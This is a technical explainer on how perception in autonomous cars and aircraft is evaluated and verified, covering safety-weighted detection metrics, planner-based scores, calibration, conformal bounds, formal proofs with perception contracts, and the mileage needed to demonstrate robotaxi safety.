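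Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, express the difference as the braking that a missed object would require. If the object is standing still R metres ahead, the car's speed is v and its reaction time is t, their equations reduce to

deceleration = v² ÷ 2(R − vt)

With their reaction time of 0.3 seconds, a car at 50 km/h must brake at about 6.1 metres per second squared to stop for the pedestrian, which falls in their most severe category. If the car travels another ten metres before detector B finds her, it must brake at 16.5 metres per second squared, above the 10 they give as the physical limit. It doesn't need to brake for the parked car.

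For false alarms, Kaul and colleagues add up the speed a car would lose by braking for something that isn't there. This measure can reverse a ranking based on the number of false alarms. On nuScenes, one detector reported more phantom cars than another (40,172 against 36,239), but its phantoms were shorter-lived and would have caused about a third less unnecessary braking. On Argoverse 2, another public dataset, the order switched. Across both datasets, 65% to 93% of errors were below the thresholds they set for concern.

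Those thresholds are a poor guide to how many dangerous errors remain. The method first checks whether a collision is physically possible, but it does so without lane information, so it includes oncoming traffic on the other side of the road. About 90% of the missed cars in its two worst categories were not in the test car's path. Kaul and colleagues recommend using the scores to choose which errors to examine, not to certify a detector as safe.

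Other scores take into account which objects matter most. In a KITTI scene in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025), a detector finds five of nine objects with no false alarms. Its precision is 100% and its recall 56%, but its safety score is zero because one of the missed objects is a cyclist in danger. The zero reflects the right error, but a detector that missed three cyclists could not score lower. *EPSM* (2025) scores lane detection together with object detection because an error in one can change how serious an error in the other is.

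The direction of an error matters too. A box one metre too close to the car has the same IoU as a box one metre too far away, but only the second overstates how much room the car has. Liao and colleagues' score rewards boxes that cover the whole object as seen from the car and are no farther away than the object. In their earlier simulations, the score combined with NDS had a correlation of 0.925 with the collision rate, compared with 0.806 for NDS alone and 0.699 for mAP. They also trained a driving network with a similar measure as part of its objective. On recorded scenes, the collision rate of its planned paths fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, but its NDS also fell slightly, from 52.4% to 51.5%, so selecting by NDS would have favoured the network with more collisions.

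### Does the error change the plan?

Instead of deciding in advance which errors matter, a tester can give the detections to a planner and see whether it plans anything different. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, do this as follows:

1. They train a neural network to predict where a car will drive, using a map and the true boxes of surrounding objects over the past two seconds. It learns from about 1.2 million recorded paths.
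2. They give the trained network the true boxes for a test scene. For a series of moments over the next few seconds, it produces a probability for each 30-centimetre square of road that the car will be there.
3. They run it again on the same scene with the detector's boxes instead.
4. They measure how far the second set of probabilities diverges from the first.

The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives the score its name, planning KL-divergence or PKL. If p(x) is the probability of square x with the true boxes and q(x) the probability with the detected ones, then

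PKL = Σ p(x) ln(p(x) ÷ q(x))

summed over all squares and all moments, and averaged over scenes. A perfect detector scores zero.

In a simplified case, the planner has two options, stopping for the pedestrian ahead or driving on. With the true boxes, it gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%. If the pedestrian's box is missing, the probabilities reverse, and the divergence is 0.9 ln 9 + 0.1 ln(1/9), or about 1.76. If only the distant parked car's box is missing, the probability of stopping might fall from 90% to 88%, for a divergence of about 0.002. The divergences for detectors A and B, which NDS did not distinguish, therefore differ by a factor of almost 900.

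Philion and colleagues found the same pattern in real scenes. When they deleted five vehicles at a time from the true boxes, NDS stayed roughly constant whichever five they chose. PKL was worse when the missing vehicles were close or fast, though nobody had programmed it to weight vehicles by distance or speed.

They then asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, which of two sets of errors in the same scene was more dangerous. In 730 responses on 75 scenes, the workers agreed with PKL 79% of the time and with NDS 21%. The two scores disagreed on all of these scenes, so the 79% doesn't apply to scenes in general. Some workers also seem to have misunderstood the task. One commented that the car "runs into an object", when the clip showed only a detection error. The result is decent evidence that PKL captures something NDS leaves out, but it comes from untrained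 people judging two-second animations rather than from crash data.

Li and Yang object that the size of a change in plan doesn't show how much harm it does. A car might make a wide detour around a traffic cone that doesn't exist, which does little harm, or shift slightly and hit a real one. They propose measuring how an error affects the planner's own estimate of how good each action is, called its utility. In one of their examples, a cone stands at the edge of the road, but perception places it in the car's path. Driving into a cone has a utility of −10, braking hard −5, and driving past 0. The planner estimates −10 for driving on, so it brakes and gets −5 when it could have had 0, a loss of 5. If perception had moved the cone a little but left it at the edge, the car would still have driven past and lost nothing, however large the error looked on a map.

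This deals with the difference between change and harm, but the planner's faults still affect the results of both methods. Even with perfect boxes, the network that Philion and colleagues trained predicted the car's future position with an average error of 1.27 metres. A systematic fault would be worse. Uber's software in 2018, for example, did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. A planner with the same gap might well not respond to a jaywalker at the roadside, and both methods would then barely penalise a detector that missed every jaywalker.

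Schreier and colleagues tested how well such scores predict driving. They put 16 versions of lidar detectors into the same driving software and ran each on 36 routes in CARLA. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the driving results, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

| Score | Overall driving score | Number of collisions |
|---|---|---|
| NDS | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| Average precision | 0.805 | 0.903 |
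| Average difference between planned paths | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| Difference between the paths' end points | 0.703 | 0.653 |

The two planner-based scores did worse than the ordinary ones, but Schreier and colleagues did not test PKL, and with 16 detectors and one planner the small differences mean little. Average precision weighted towards nearby objects predicted collisions better than any score in the table, with a correlation of 0.955. A simple score that counts close objects more heavily may therefore be good enough for ranking detectors. A planner is more useful for finding which of one detector's errors would have changed what the car did.

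### From a safety target to a detection rate

None of these scores shows how good a detector has to be. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, derives this requirement from a safety target for an aircraft system that looks for "No Entry" signs during taxiing and warns the crew. Under the safety assessment, the system may overlook a sign on at most 2 in 10,000 taxi operations. It has time to process 12 images of each sign, and it confirms the sign if the sign is detected in at least six.

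The system therefore fails if it misses the sign in seven or more images. If each image has an independent probability m of a miss, the probability of failure is

Σ C(12, i) mⁱ (1 − m)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. This reaches the limit of 2 in 10,000 when m is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, for which the formula gives about 0.5 in 10,000. A detector that misses one image in ten is good enough, which is a much easier target than the system's failure rate might suggest. To limit the uncertainty in the measured rate, Pai calculates that a tester needs 26,393 independent samples.

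The weak point is the assumption that the detector's misses on images of the same sign are independent. Suppose low sun hides one sign in 1,000 throughout the approach. This adds at most 0.001 to the miss rate per image, so the detector can still pass the test at 0.1. But the system will fail on at least 10 in 10,000 operations, five times the limit. A requirement on whole approaches, such as a limit on how often the detector misses seven of the 12 images, would catch this. But testing it would take far more data, because the 12 images of one sign would count as a single sample.

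Requirements also go out of date. For *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 16 people who work on car perception and found that specifications often lag behind new sensors and retrained models. A new camera with a different range can invalidate a numerical requirement derived for the old one.

A single detection rate doesn't show the conditions under which it was measured, so some researchers list the conditions. In *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025) start with things that degrade a camera image, such as a scratched lens, a loose mounting or low light. They give each a few possible states and combine the states into a grid. Each row becomes a requirement, for example that a car 50 metres from a crossing must correctly locate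 the pedestrians on or near it when the lens is slightly scratched and everything else is normal. Testers can then count how many rows they have covered.

The difficulty is the number of rows. Shahbeigi and colleagues divide the factors into five groups, whose grids have 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 rows after they remove impossible combinations. Testing the groups separately takes 252 rows, and combining them takes about 81 million. Separate grids leave out some obviously dangerous combinations, such as a scratched lens on a sensor dazzled by the sun, because the two factors belong to different groups. Shahbeigi and colleagues report no experiments yet and leave the choice of which combinations to test first to future work. Even testing every row would not give a failure rate, because common and very rare situations each count as one row.

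### Testing stated confidence

A detector will sometimes be wrong, so it also matters whether its confidence is accurate. To check calibration, a tester groups detections by stated confidence and compares each group with the ground truth. Here is an invented example with 1,000 detections:

| Average stated confidence | Detections | Correct | Actual rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 200 | 118 | 59% | 4 points |
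| 75% | 300 | 216 | 72% | 3 points |
| 95% | 500 | 440 | 88% | 7 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of detections in each group:

0.2 × 4 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.5 × 7 = 5.2 percentage points

In the group where the detector is most confident, 12% of detections are wrong, when only 5% should be. Developers can often reduce this gap by rescaling the confidence scores using a separate set of labelled data.

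A low calibration error isn't enough by itself. A detector that gave every detection here a confidence of 77.4%, the overall rate of correct answers, would have an error of zero, but its confidence would be useless for telling correct detections from incorrect ones. The average can also hide bad calibration in rare conditions, as with the hundred frames of glare in the previous section. It also leaves out objects the detector missed, such as a pedestrian, because they have no confidence score and so aren't in the table.

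Conformal prediction turns an estimate into a range that contains the true value at a guaranteed minimum rate. Suppose a tester has 99 labelled pedestrians that were not used in training. The tester measures the distance between each pedestrian's estimated and true positions, and sorts these errors from smallest to largest. If the 90th error is 0.8 metres, the system draws a circle with a radius of 0.8 metres around its estimate for each new pedestrian. The circle will contain the true position at least 90% of the time. In general, for n examples and a permitted failure rate α, the radius is the kth smallest error, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.

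The guarantee holds however bad the network is, because a worse network gets larger circles. It requires the new cases to be exchangeable with the old ones, which roughly means that they come from the same mixture of conditions and that their order carries no information. Ninety-nine frames of one pedestrian would not meet this requirement. A 90% guarantee is also an average over all conditions, so coverage can be much lower in some of them. If nine-tenths of cases are in daylight, a system could cover 95% of those and only 45% of the ones at night and still reach 90% overall. Higher rates need more data. For 99.99%, the tester needs at least 9,999 examples, and with exactly that many, the radius is the largest error on the list.

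Coverage is only half of the test, because a circle as wide as the road will always contain the pedestrian and tell the car nothing. Testers therefore need to report the size of the ranges too. (Bounds of this kind resemble perception contracts, which take the place of the perception network in a proof.)

### Inputs unlike the training data

Both methods depend on test data that resembles what the system will meet. Out-of-distribution detection is meant to flag when the system meets something different. A typical detector calculates how far a new image is from the training images, often using the perception network's internal numbers, and raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold. Tesla's software for detecting blinded cameras has a similar but narrower purpose.

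*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses traffic signs to show that "unlike the training data" can mean several things. A Chinese sign is outside the operational design domain of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the training data may contain too few pictures of it for the network to learn it. Even with enough pictures, the network may have failed to learn a sign because of how its developers trained it. A check on whether the car is in Europe will detect only the first problem. A comparison with the training images may detect the first two but miss the third, because the image resembles those in the training data.

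Shifts can also come from inside the vehicle. Hodge and colleagues mention blurred camera images and a program that reads a Fahrenheit temperature as Celsius. In the simplest kind of shift, which they call covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answers don't. For example, the system should still recognize a pedestrian at night, though the pixels are quite different from those in the daytime training images.

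To test an out-of-distribution detector, testers show it both familiar and unfamiliar inputs and count the missed alarms and false alarms. Suppose it catches 95% of unfamiliar frames and raises a false alarm on 5% of familiar ones. If one frame in 10,000 is unfamiliar, only about one alarm in 500 is real, so the car can't stop for every alarm. The testers also have to choose the unfamiliar inputs, and a good result on ones that are easy to think of, such as fog and foreign signs, is weak evidence that the detector will catch those nobody thought of.

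A system can also read an unfamiliar image correctly and misread a familiar one. A car may correctly detect a bright purple lorry unlike anything in its training data, and miss an ordinary pedestrian on an ordinary afternoon. A tester who wants to use the alarm as a safety measure should report the share of perception errors it catches, particularly those that would have changed what the car did.

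## Can correct interpretation be proved?

A detector can interpret every image in a test set correctly and still misread a new one. Chip designers can go beyond testing and prove that a design meets its requirements in every possible case. According to *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017), such a proof needs a model of the system, a model of its environment, and a precise statement of the property to be proved. Software then checks whether the property holds and, if it doesn't, typically produces a counterexample.

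The first difficulty in proving that a network interprets camera images correctly is stating the property to be proved. Seshia and colleagues ask what the specification would be for software that distinguishes humans from other objects. A proof that it recognises every pedestrian would need a definition, in pixel values, of all the images that show a pedestrian. Nobody can write that definition, which is why developers train a network on examples instead.

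Much of the research uses one example, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. Its network, TaxiNet, uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line in metres and the angle between its heading and the line in degrees. A controller steers to reduce both. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) uses a small network that does the same task from a greyscale image of only 8 by 16 pixels.

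A verification tool can prove properties of a small network by taking a range for each input and calculating a range for each output. Suppose one unit in a network outputs 2x − y, or zero if that is negative. If x is between 0.4 and 0.6 and y is between 0 and 0.1, the output is between 0.7 and 1.2. The tool does this for every unit, layer by layer. These ranges always contain the true values but are often too wide to prove the property, so the tool splits the input ranges into smaller ones and repeats the calculation.

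This works for networks that read a few numbers, such as those that imitate the ACAS X collision avoidance logic for aircraft. But an 8 by 16 image has 128 inputs, and splitting each just once gives about 3 × 10³⁸ combinations, nearly all of which look nothing like a runway. Researchers therefore mostly settled for proving that small changes to the pixels of a given image do not change the output much. Katz and colleagues note that this leaves out ordinary variation such as lighting and skid marks.

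Seshia and colleagues suggest specifying the behaviour of the whole system instead. For example, the requirement that an aircraft stay on the runway is easy to write down in metres. The proof must then link the aircraft's true position to the network's estimate of it. Researchers have done this in three main ways.

### Replacing the camera with a generator

Katz and colleagues replace the camera with a second neural network that draws runway images. Their method works as follows:

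1. They collect 10,000 images from a flight simulator, at random positions and headings along 200 metres of one runway.
2. They train a generator to draw the image for a given position and heading. It also takes two extra numbers, called latents, which account for differences between images from the same position, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view.
3. They connect the generator's output to the input of the network that steers the aircraft. The combined network has four inputs instead of 128.
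4. They divide the possible positions and headings into a grid of 128 by 128 cells. For each cell, a verification tool calculates the smallest and largest steering command that any position, heading and latents in range could produce.
5. From these commands they work out which cells the aircraft could be in one step later. They mark every cell off the runway as unsafe, then every cell from which the aircraft might reach a marked cell, and repeat until nothing changes.

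The aircraft is guaranteed to stay on the runway if it starts in an unmarked cell. When the heading error is reasonably small, the unmarked cells cover the whole width of the runway. The marked cells on the runway are near its edges, with the aircraft pointing outwards. The result for these cells is inconclusive, because the calculated ranges are wider than the real ones. Katz and colleagues also calculated where the aircraft could be after starting anywhere on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees. Within 16 seconds, the possible states had shrunk to a small region near the centre line.

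The guarantee covers only images that the generator can produce. Including some unrealistic images does not invalidate the proof, though it may make the proof harder to complete. Leaving out realistic images is dangerous. One generator that Katz and colleagues tried seemed to produce only the stretches between the dashes of the centre line, so a proof based on it would have assumed that the aircraft never reached a dash.

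Katz and colleagues checked for such gaps by searching for the generated image closest to each of the 10,000 training images. The generator they chose for the proof produced much closer matches than the one that left out the dashes. But the matches still weren't exact, and a network can respond differently to two similar images. The check also can't reveal anything missing from the training images. They left other weather and times of day to future work.

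### Giving the generator a sun

The generator's latents have no physical meaning, so the proof can't be used to tell which lighting conditions it covers. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, September 2026) replaces them with physical quantities. Its "world model" is a model of what the camera would record, not the system's own picture of its surroundings. In the main test, a car has to stop before a stationary obstacle. A network estimates the distance from a 32 by 32 pixel image, and a controller sets the brakes 20 times a second. In the colour version, the only latent is the height of the sun, from the horizon to directly overhead. The proof allows the sun's height to change to any value in this range at every step, so it also covers lighting changes that can't really happen.

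The new camera model is also more accurate. On a standard measure of structural similarity, where 1 means two images are identical, it scored 0.823 on colour images outside its training set, compared with 0.489 for the earlier generator. It has about 29,000 parameters, compared with the earlier generator's 3.86 million.

Akinwande and colleagues then divided the possible starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. For each cell, they first simulated thousands of starts to look for a crash. If they found none, they tried to prove that a crash was impossible, working forwards from the start and then backwards from a collision. The table compares their results with those of Cai, Fan and Bak, who introduced the benchmark.

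| Images and camera model | Method | Proved safe | Crash found | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, earlier generator | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grey, earlier generator | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour, new camera model | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

No controller could have avoided most of the crashes. Full braking in this benchmark is about 7.9 metres per second squared, which is too weak to stop in time from roughly 32% of the starting combinations. The researchers had so far analysed only three of the undecided colour cells.

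The complete proof, on grey images, relies on the earlier generator, which imitates the camera poorly. Its images have a structural similarity of only 0.449 to the real grey ones. The colour result uses a better imitation but a simpler network for estimating distance. The original network had an average error of 0.17 metres, compared with 0.38 for the simpler one, but was much harder to analyse. In about ten GPU-hours, the method proved 120 cells safe with the simpler network and 10 with the original. Developers may therefore have to accept a less accurate network to get a proof.

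### From error rates to a probability

The second approach replaces both the camera and the network with a table of how often the network is wrong. In a simple invented example, a tester shows the network 1,000 images taken at the centre of a taxiway and 1,000 taken near its edge:

| True position | Estimated as centre | Estimated as edge |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | 900 | 100 |
| Edge | 200 | 800 |

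Such a table is called a confusion matrix. Suppose that an aircraft at the centre of the taxiway stays there if the network is right, but a needless correction moves it to the edge if the network is wrong. At the edge, a correct estimate brings it back to the centre and a wrong one lets it roll off the taxiway. If the probability of error is 0.1 at the centre and 0.2 at the edge, an aircraft starting at the centre has a 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%, probability of leaving the taxiway within two moves. Over ten moves, the probability rises to about 16%. A system whose next state depends only on its present state and fixed probabilities is a Markov chain, and standard software can analyse much larger ones.

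Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, did this for Boeing's TaxiNet with 11,108 images. They divided the taxiway, which extends 8 metres to each side of the centre line, into five zones, and the aircraft's heading into three. The results for heading were:

| True heading | Estimated as straight | Estimated as left | Estimated as right |
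|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

The network was right 96% of the time when the aircraft was pointing left but only 52% of the time when it was pointing right, perhaps because of where the camera was mounted. The overall accuracy of 70% doesn't show this difference, but the Markov chain accounts for it.

Multiplying out the probabilities in the published model gives an aircraft that starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead, about a 0.9% chance of leaving the taxiway within three moves and about a 21% chance within 29 moves. The model is too coarse to estimate how often a real aircraft would leave a taxiway, because a single wrong command can move the aircraft a whole zone sideways. The figures are more useful for comparing designs.

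For example, Păsăreanu and colleagues tested a run-time guard that rejects an image if certain values inside the network match a pattern associated with large errors. The system then takes another picture, and aborts after ten rejections in a row. The guard rejected 18% of the images and, in the same three-move calculation, cut the chance of leaving the taxiway from 0.9% to 0.4%. But the model treats rejections as independent, so it will underestimate how often the system aborts if low sun spoils several pictures in a row.

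The error rates are themselves estimates. In the invented example, there were 200 mistakes in 1,000 images at the edge, so the 95% confidence interval for the true rate there is about 17.5% to 22.5%. At the centre, it is 8.1% to 11.9%. Combining the ends of these ranges gives a probability of between 1.4% and 2.7% of leaving within two moves. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated such intervals for TaxiNet at confidence levels from 95% to 99%, and found that they were narrower with the guard. They could calculate them only for three moves, because longer calculations did not finish within two hours. They also left out errors that never occurred in the data, such as mistaking a left heading for a right one. A true rate of up to about 0.14% is still compatible with seeing no such errors in 2,101 images.

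These results hold only if the images are representative of those the aircraft will meet, conditions do not change, and errors depend only on the aircraft's current position and heading. If every mistake at the centre of the invented taxiway led to another at the edge, the chance of leaving the taxiway within two moves would be 10% instead of 2%. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) says that many methods treat each image separately in this way, and leaves models of errors over time to future work.

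### Perception contracts

In the third approach, engineers ask how large the network's errors can be before the system becomes unsafe. Suppose an aircraft is p metres from the centre line, on a taxiway that again extends 8 metres to each side. At each step the controller moves it back by a fifth of its estimated offset, and wind pushes it sideways by w, which is at most 1 metre in either direction. If the estimate is wrong by e metres, the next offset is

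p′ = p − 0.2(p + e) + w = 0.8p − 0.2e + w

In the worst case, the aircraft ends up 0.8|p| + 0.2|e| + 1 metres from the line. This is no more than 8 metres as long as

|e| ≤ 35 − 4|p|

The network's error is allowed to be up to 3 metres at the edge, where p is 8, and up to 19 metres halfway to the edge. If the error always stays within these limits, the aircraft will stay on the taxiway, and the proof of this uses no images.

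Such a limit is called a perception contract. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) defines it by two conditions. Correctness means the system is safe whenever the estimates stay within the limit, and engineers can prove this with established methods. Conformance means the network's estimates do stay within the limit, for every state and environment the contract covers. Mitra and colleagues explain that nobody can prove conformance by analysing the network, because the contract compares the network's estimate with the true position, which does not come with the image. Engineers therefore have to test conformance on labelled data.

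Li and colleagues calculate how many samples this takes. To be confident at level 1 − δ that the true conformance rate is no more than ε below the measured one, a tester needs

n = ln(1/δ) ÷ 2ε²

A margin of one percentage point at 99.9% confidence requires about 34,500 samples. The formula for this number applies to a contract chosen before the tester collects the samples. Li and colleagues fit the contract to the same samples, so measuring the rate again on new ones would be safer.

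Even a high conformance rate may not be enough, because the proof covers a journey only if every estimate in it conforms. If 99% of estimates conform and violations are independent, only 37% of journeys with 100 estimates have no violations. The proof does not cover the other 63%, though they may still be safe.

Li and colleagues use contracts to find the conditions in which a system is safe. They try to prove safety across a wide range of environments, and if the proof fails, they narrow the range and try again until they have a proof or a counterexample. They applied the method in simulation to an aircraft landing by camera and a drone flying through gates. For the aircraft, they found combinations of sun angle and background light in which the landing was provably safe, given the contract, and identified a low sun as a possible cause of failure. The method derives at least part of the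 operational design domain from the safety requirement, whereas developers usually start from their own judgement about what the system can handle.

### Correcting the estimate during the drive

A contract starts from the true position, which is not available in a moving car or aircraft. Reversing the contract solves this by giving all the true positions compatible with a particular estimate. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) tested this on a quadcopter with a camera in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*. The quadcopter landed safely on its pad when the controller used the reversed contract, but failed to without it.

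*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) applies the idea to a simulated car that follows its lane behind another vehicle. A network trained on about 5,000 examples turns each estimate into a set of states that the car might really be in. The controller then acts as if the car were in the most dangerous of these. For example, if the vehicle ahead might be 15 to 25 metres away, the car drives as if the gap were 15.

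The researchers tried 54 combinations of road, weather and controller:

| Source of the estimates | Safe runs out of 54 |
|---|---|
| True values from the simulator | 54 |
| Ordinary perception networks | 9 |
| The same networks with correction | 42 |

The first row shows that the controllers were not the sole cause of the failures. The correction made 33 of the 45 unsafe runs safe, and the corrected runs took only 2.8% longer on average than runs with perfect perception. Miao and colleagues chose extreme weather for five of their six settings, so the 73% success rate does not apply to ordinary driving.

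They also prove that the corrected system is always safe if the set always contains the true state. On test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. In all 12 runs that stayed unsafe, the true state had been outside the set at some point. Nine of those runs used the same one of the three steering methods, so how much harm results when the true state is outside the set seems to depend on the controller as well as the network.

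### Working backwards from the requirement

The limit of 35 − 4|p| came from the controller, the wind and the width of the taxiway. It is the loosest limit that works, since any larger error could put the aircraft off the taxiway in the worst case. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes software that derives such conditions automatically. The software first checks that the system would be safe with perfect perception, which exposes faults in the controller. It then computes the weakest assumption about the network's estimates that still guarantees safety.

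Developers can use the result as a requirement before they have trained a network. They can also use it as an alarm during operation if they restrict it to sequences of estimates, which the system can observe. But because the system can't observe its true position, the restricted alarm has to reject any sequence of estimates that could be dangerous from some position, including many that are harmless from the actual one.

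Seshia and colleagues propose doing the same for the environment, under the name introspective environment modelling. A car that has to keep a minimum distance from other objects would come with a list of assumptions sufficient for it to do so, for instance about how other vehicles move. The car would check whether these assumptions held as it drove. Ideally they would be as weak as possible, but the car also has to check them quickly, so developers may have to accept stronger ones.

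Existing proofs seldom include such a list. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on the control and verification of physical systems. Over half of the subject labels they assigned concerned the mathematical model, and only 8.5% concerned sensing or perception. Some of these papers may not involve a camera, so the low share does not prove neglect. But the survey also found that perception assumptions were used less often for safety guarantees than for performance guarantees, which is harder to excuse.

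Developers can retest stated assumptions before a system moves somewhere new. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* does this with a Markov model that has a range for each error rate instead of a single figure. The researchers first calculate the highest probability of failure for any rates within the ranges. They then collect data in the new environment and calculate how likely it is that the new rates fall within the old ranges. Together, the two calculations give a guarantee such as 90% confidence that the system is safe on at least 99% of runs.

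In the invented taxiway example, the range for the error rate at the edge was 17.5% to 22.5%. Suppose the network makes 30 mistakes in 100 new images taken in rain. If every error rate was equally plausible beforehand, the probability that the new rate is within the old range is only a few per cent, so the old guarantee is almost worthless in rain. Even with 20 mistakes in 100, the middle of the old range, the probability is a little under half, because 100 images are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The method therefore needs a lot of data from the new environment, but it calculates the probability that the old range still applies, whereas other proofs assume that it does.

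### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Seshia and Barrett, propose building powerful AI systems in general around proofs of this kind. Their approach has three parts: a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the model. They call the first part a world model. The verifier uses this model, which is separate from any representation of the world inside the AI system.

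One objection is that nobody can prove the model matches the world. For TaxiNet, the model had to cover one taxiway, but for an AI system that acts among people, it would have to cover how people respond. Seshia and colleagues themselves wrote in 2017 that for a car in rush-hour traffic, it may be impossible even to define all the variables a model needs.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model does not have to be exact. It can include uncertainty and allow for more than could really happen. People can also inspect it and test it against data, which is much harder to do with the inside of a large network. This reasoning is sound, because a proof that covers more behaviour than the world contains also covers the world. But such a model is hard to build. If it allows too much, the verifier will find failures that could never occur, and Seshia and colleagues warned in 2017 that these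 could make verification useless in practice. Engineers also can't allow for something they never thought of. For example, if they had modelled a street where pedestrians cross only at crosswalks, they might have proved that Uber's 2018 software was safe.

Monitoring the assumptions while the system runs is a partial answer. It works if the system can detect a broken assumption in time and respond safely. An aircraft on a taxiway can stop, but one about to touch down has fewer options.

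Progress on proofs that include a camera has been real but narrow. Akinwande and colleagues worked on a braking problem with one stationary obstacle and two variables, distance and speed. The grey version alone took 1,043 GPU-hours. They trained and tested their camera models on simulated images, and they state that no formal guarantee connects such a model to the camera it replaces.

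## How much testing would be enough?

A proof covers only the conditions in its model, so developers also run the whole system, on the road or in simulation, and count its failures. Dangerous failures are rare, so the count is often zero. The distance the system drove determines what a tester can conclude from a count of zero.

### A run without failures

Suppose a system has a probability p of causing a death in each mile, and the miles are independent of each other. The probability that it drives n miles without a death is

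(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e⁻ᵖⁿ

To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p per mile, the test has to be long enough that a system with rate p would pass by luck only 5% of the time. The chance that such a system drives n miles without a failure is e⁻ᵖⁿ, and setting this to 0.05 gives pn = ln 20, or about 3. The system therefore has to drive about 3/p miles without a failure.

*Driving to Safety* (2016), a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied this formula to the 2013 US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. It found that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far. If one person dies during the test, the same formula with one failure allowed requires about 435 million miles.

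More common outcomes can be tested with much less driving. Kalra and Paddock put the human rate of reported injuries at 77 per 100 million miles, and a car could show that it matches this rate by driving only 3.9 million miles without a reported injury. But its injury rate may not predict its death rate, because software might not share the human ratio of about one death for every 70 reported injuries. A car that almost never runs into the back of another at low speed, but occasionally fails to see a lorry across a fast road, could have fewer injuries than human drivers and more deaths.

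### Showing an improvement

The 3/p bound shows only that a system is no worse than human drivers. Showing that it is slightly better takes far more driving, because the tester has to distinguish two similar rates. Suppose a system's true death rate is 20% below the human one. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the system about 43. Chance typically moves the system's count by six or seven deaths in either direction. For 95% confidence, the count has to be about 43 or lower, so the system would pass only about half the time.

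Kalra and Paddock calculate how many miles would give it an 80% chance of passing:

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) ÷ (H − λ))²

H is the human death rate and λ is the system's. The 1.645 comes from the 95% confidence and the 0.842 from the 80% chance of passing. The result is about 11 billion miles, which would take the fleet of 100 cars 500 years. Because the formula squares the difference between the rates, showing a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles. A large improvement takes far fewer miles to show, about 580 million by an exact calculation if the system's death rate were 80% lower.

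These figures assume a known, fixed human death rate, but the rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. The average also includes many old cars, and Koopman notes in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that newer cars like Waymo's do much better. Comparing a new robotaxi with that average credits the software with safety that comes from the car's airbags and bodywork. If the fair comparison is a death rate half as high, the required failure-free distance doubles.

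### The miles driven so far

In 2015, Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026. In October, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the total had passed 300 million, according to 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026), a Chinese news report.

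Waymo has driven more than 275 million miles, but this does not mean it has passed the test, which requires a record with no deaths. Waymo's published figures combine deaths with serious injuries, and they include a small number of such cases. The national death rate also covers motorways and country roads, whereas Waymo has driven mostly on city streets.

Other companies are much further from the target. IIHS, a road safety institute funded by US insurers, says these companies release little or no mileage data and that no national rule requires them to. Tesla announced in December 2026 that its robotaxis had driven 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* says it was unclear whether this included miles with a human supervisor. Even if nobody had died in those miles, the death rate could still have been as high as about 30 per 100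 million miles, 27 times the human rate.

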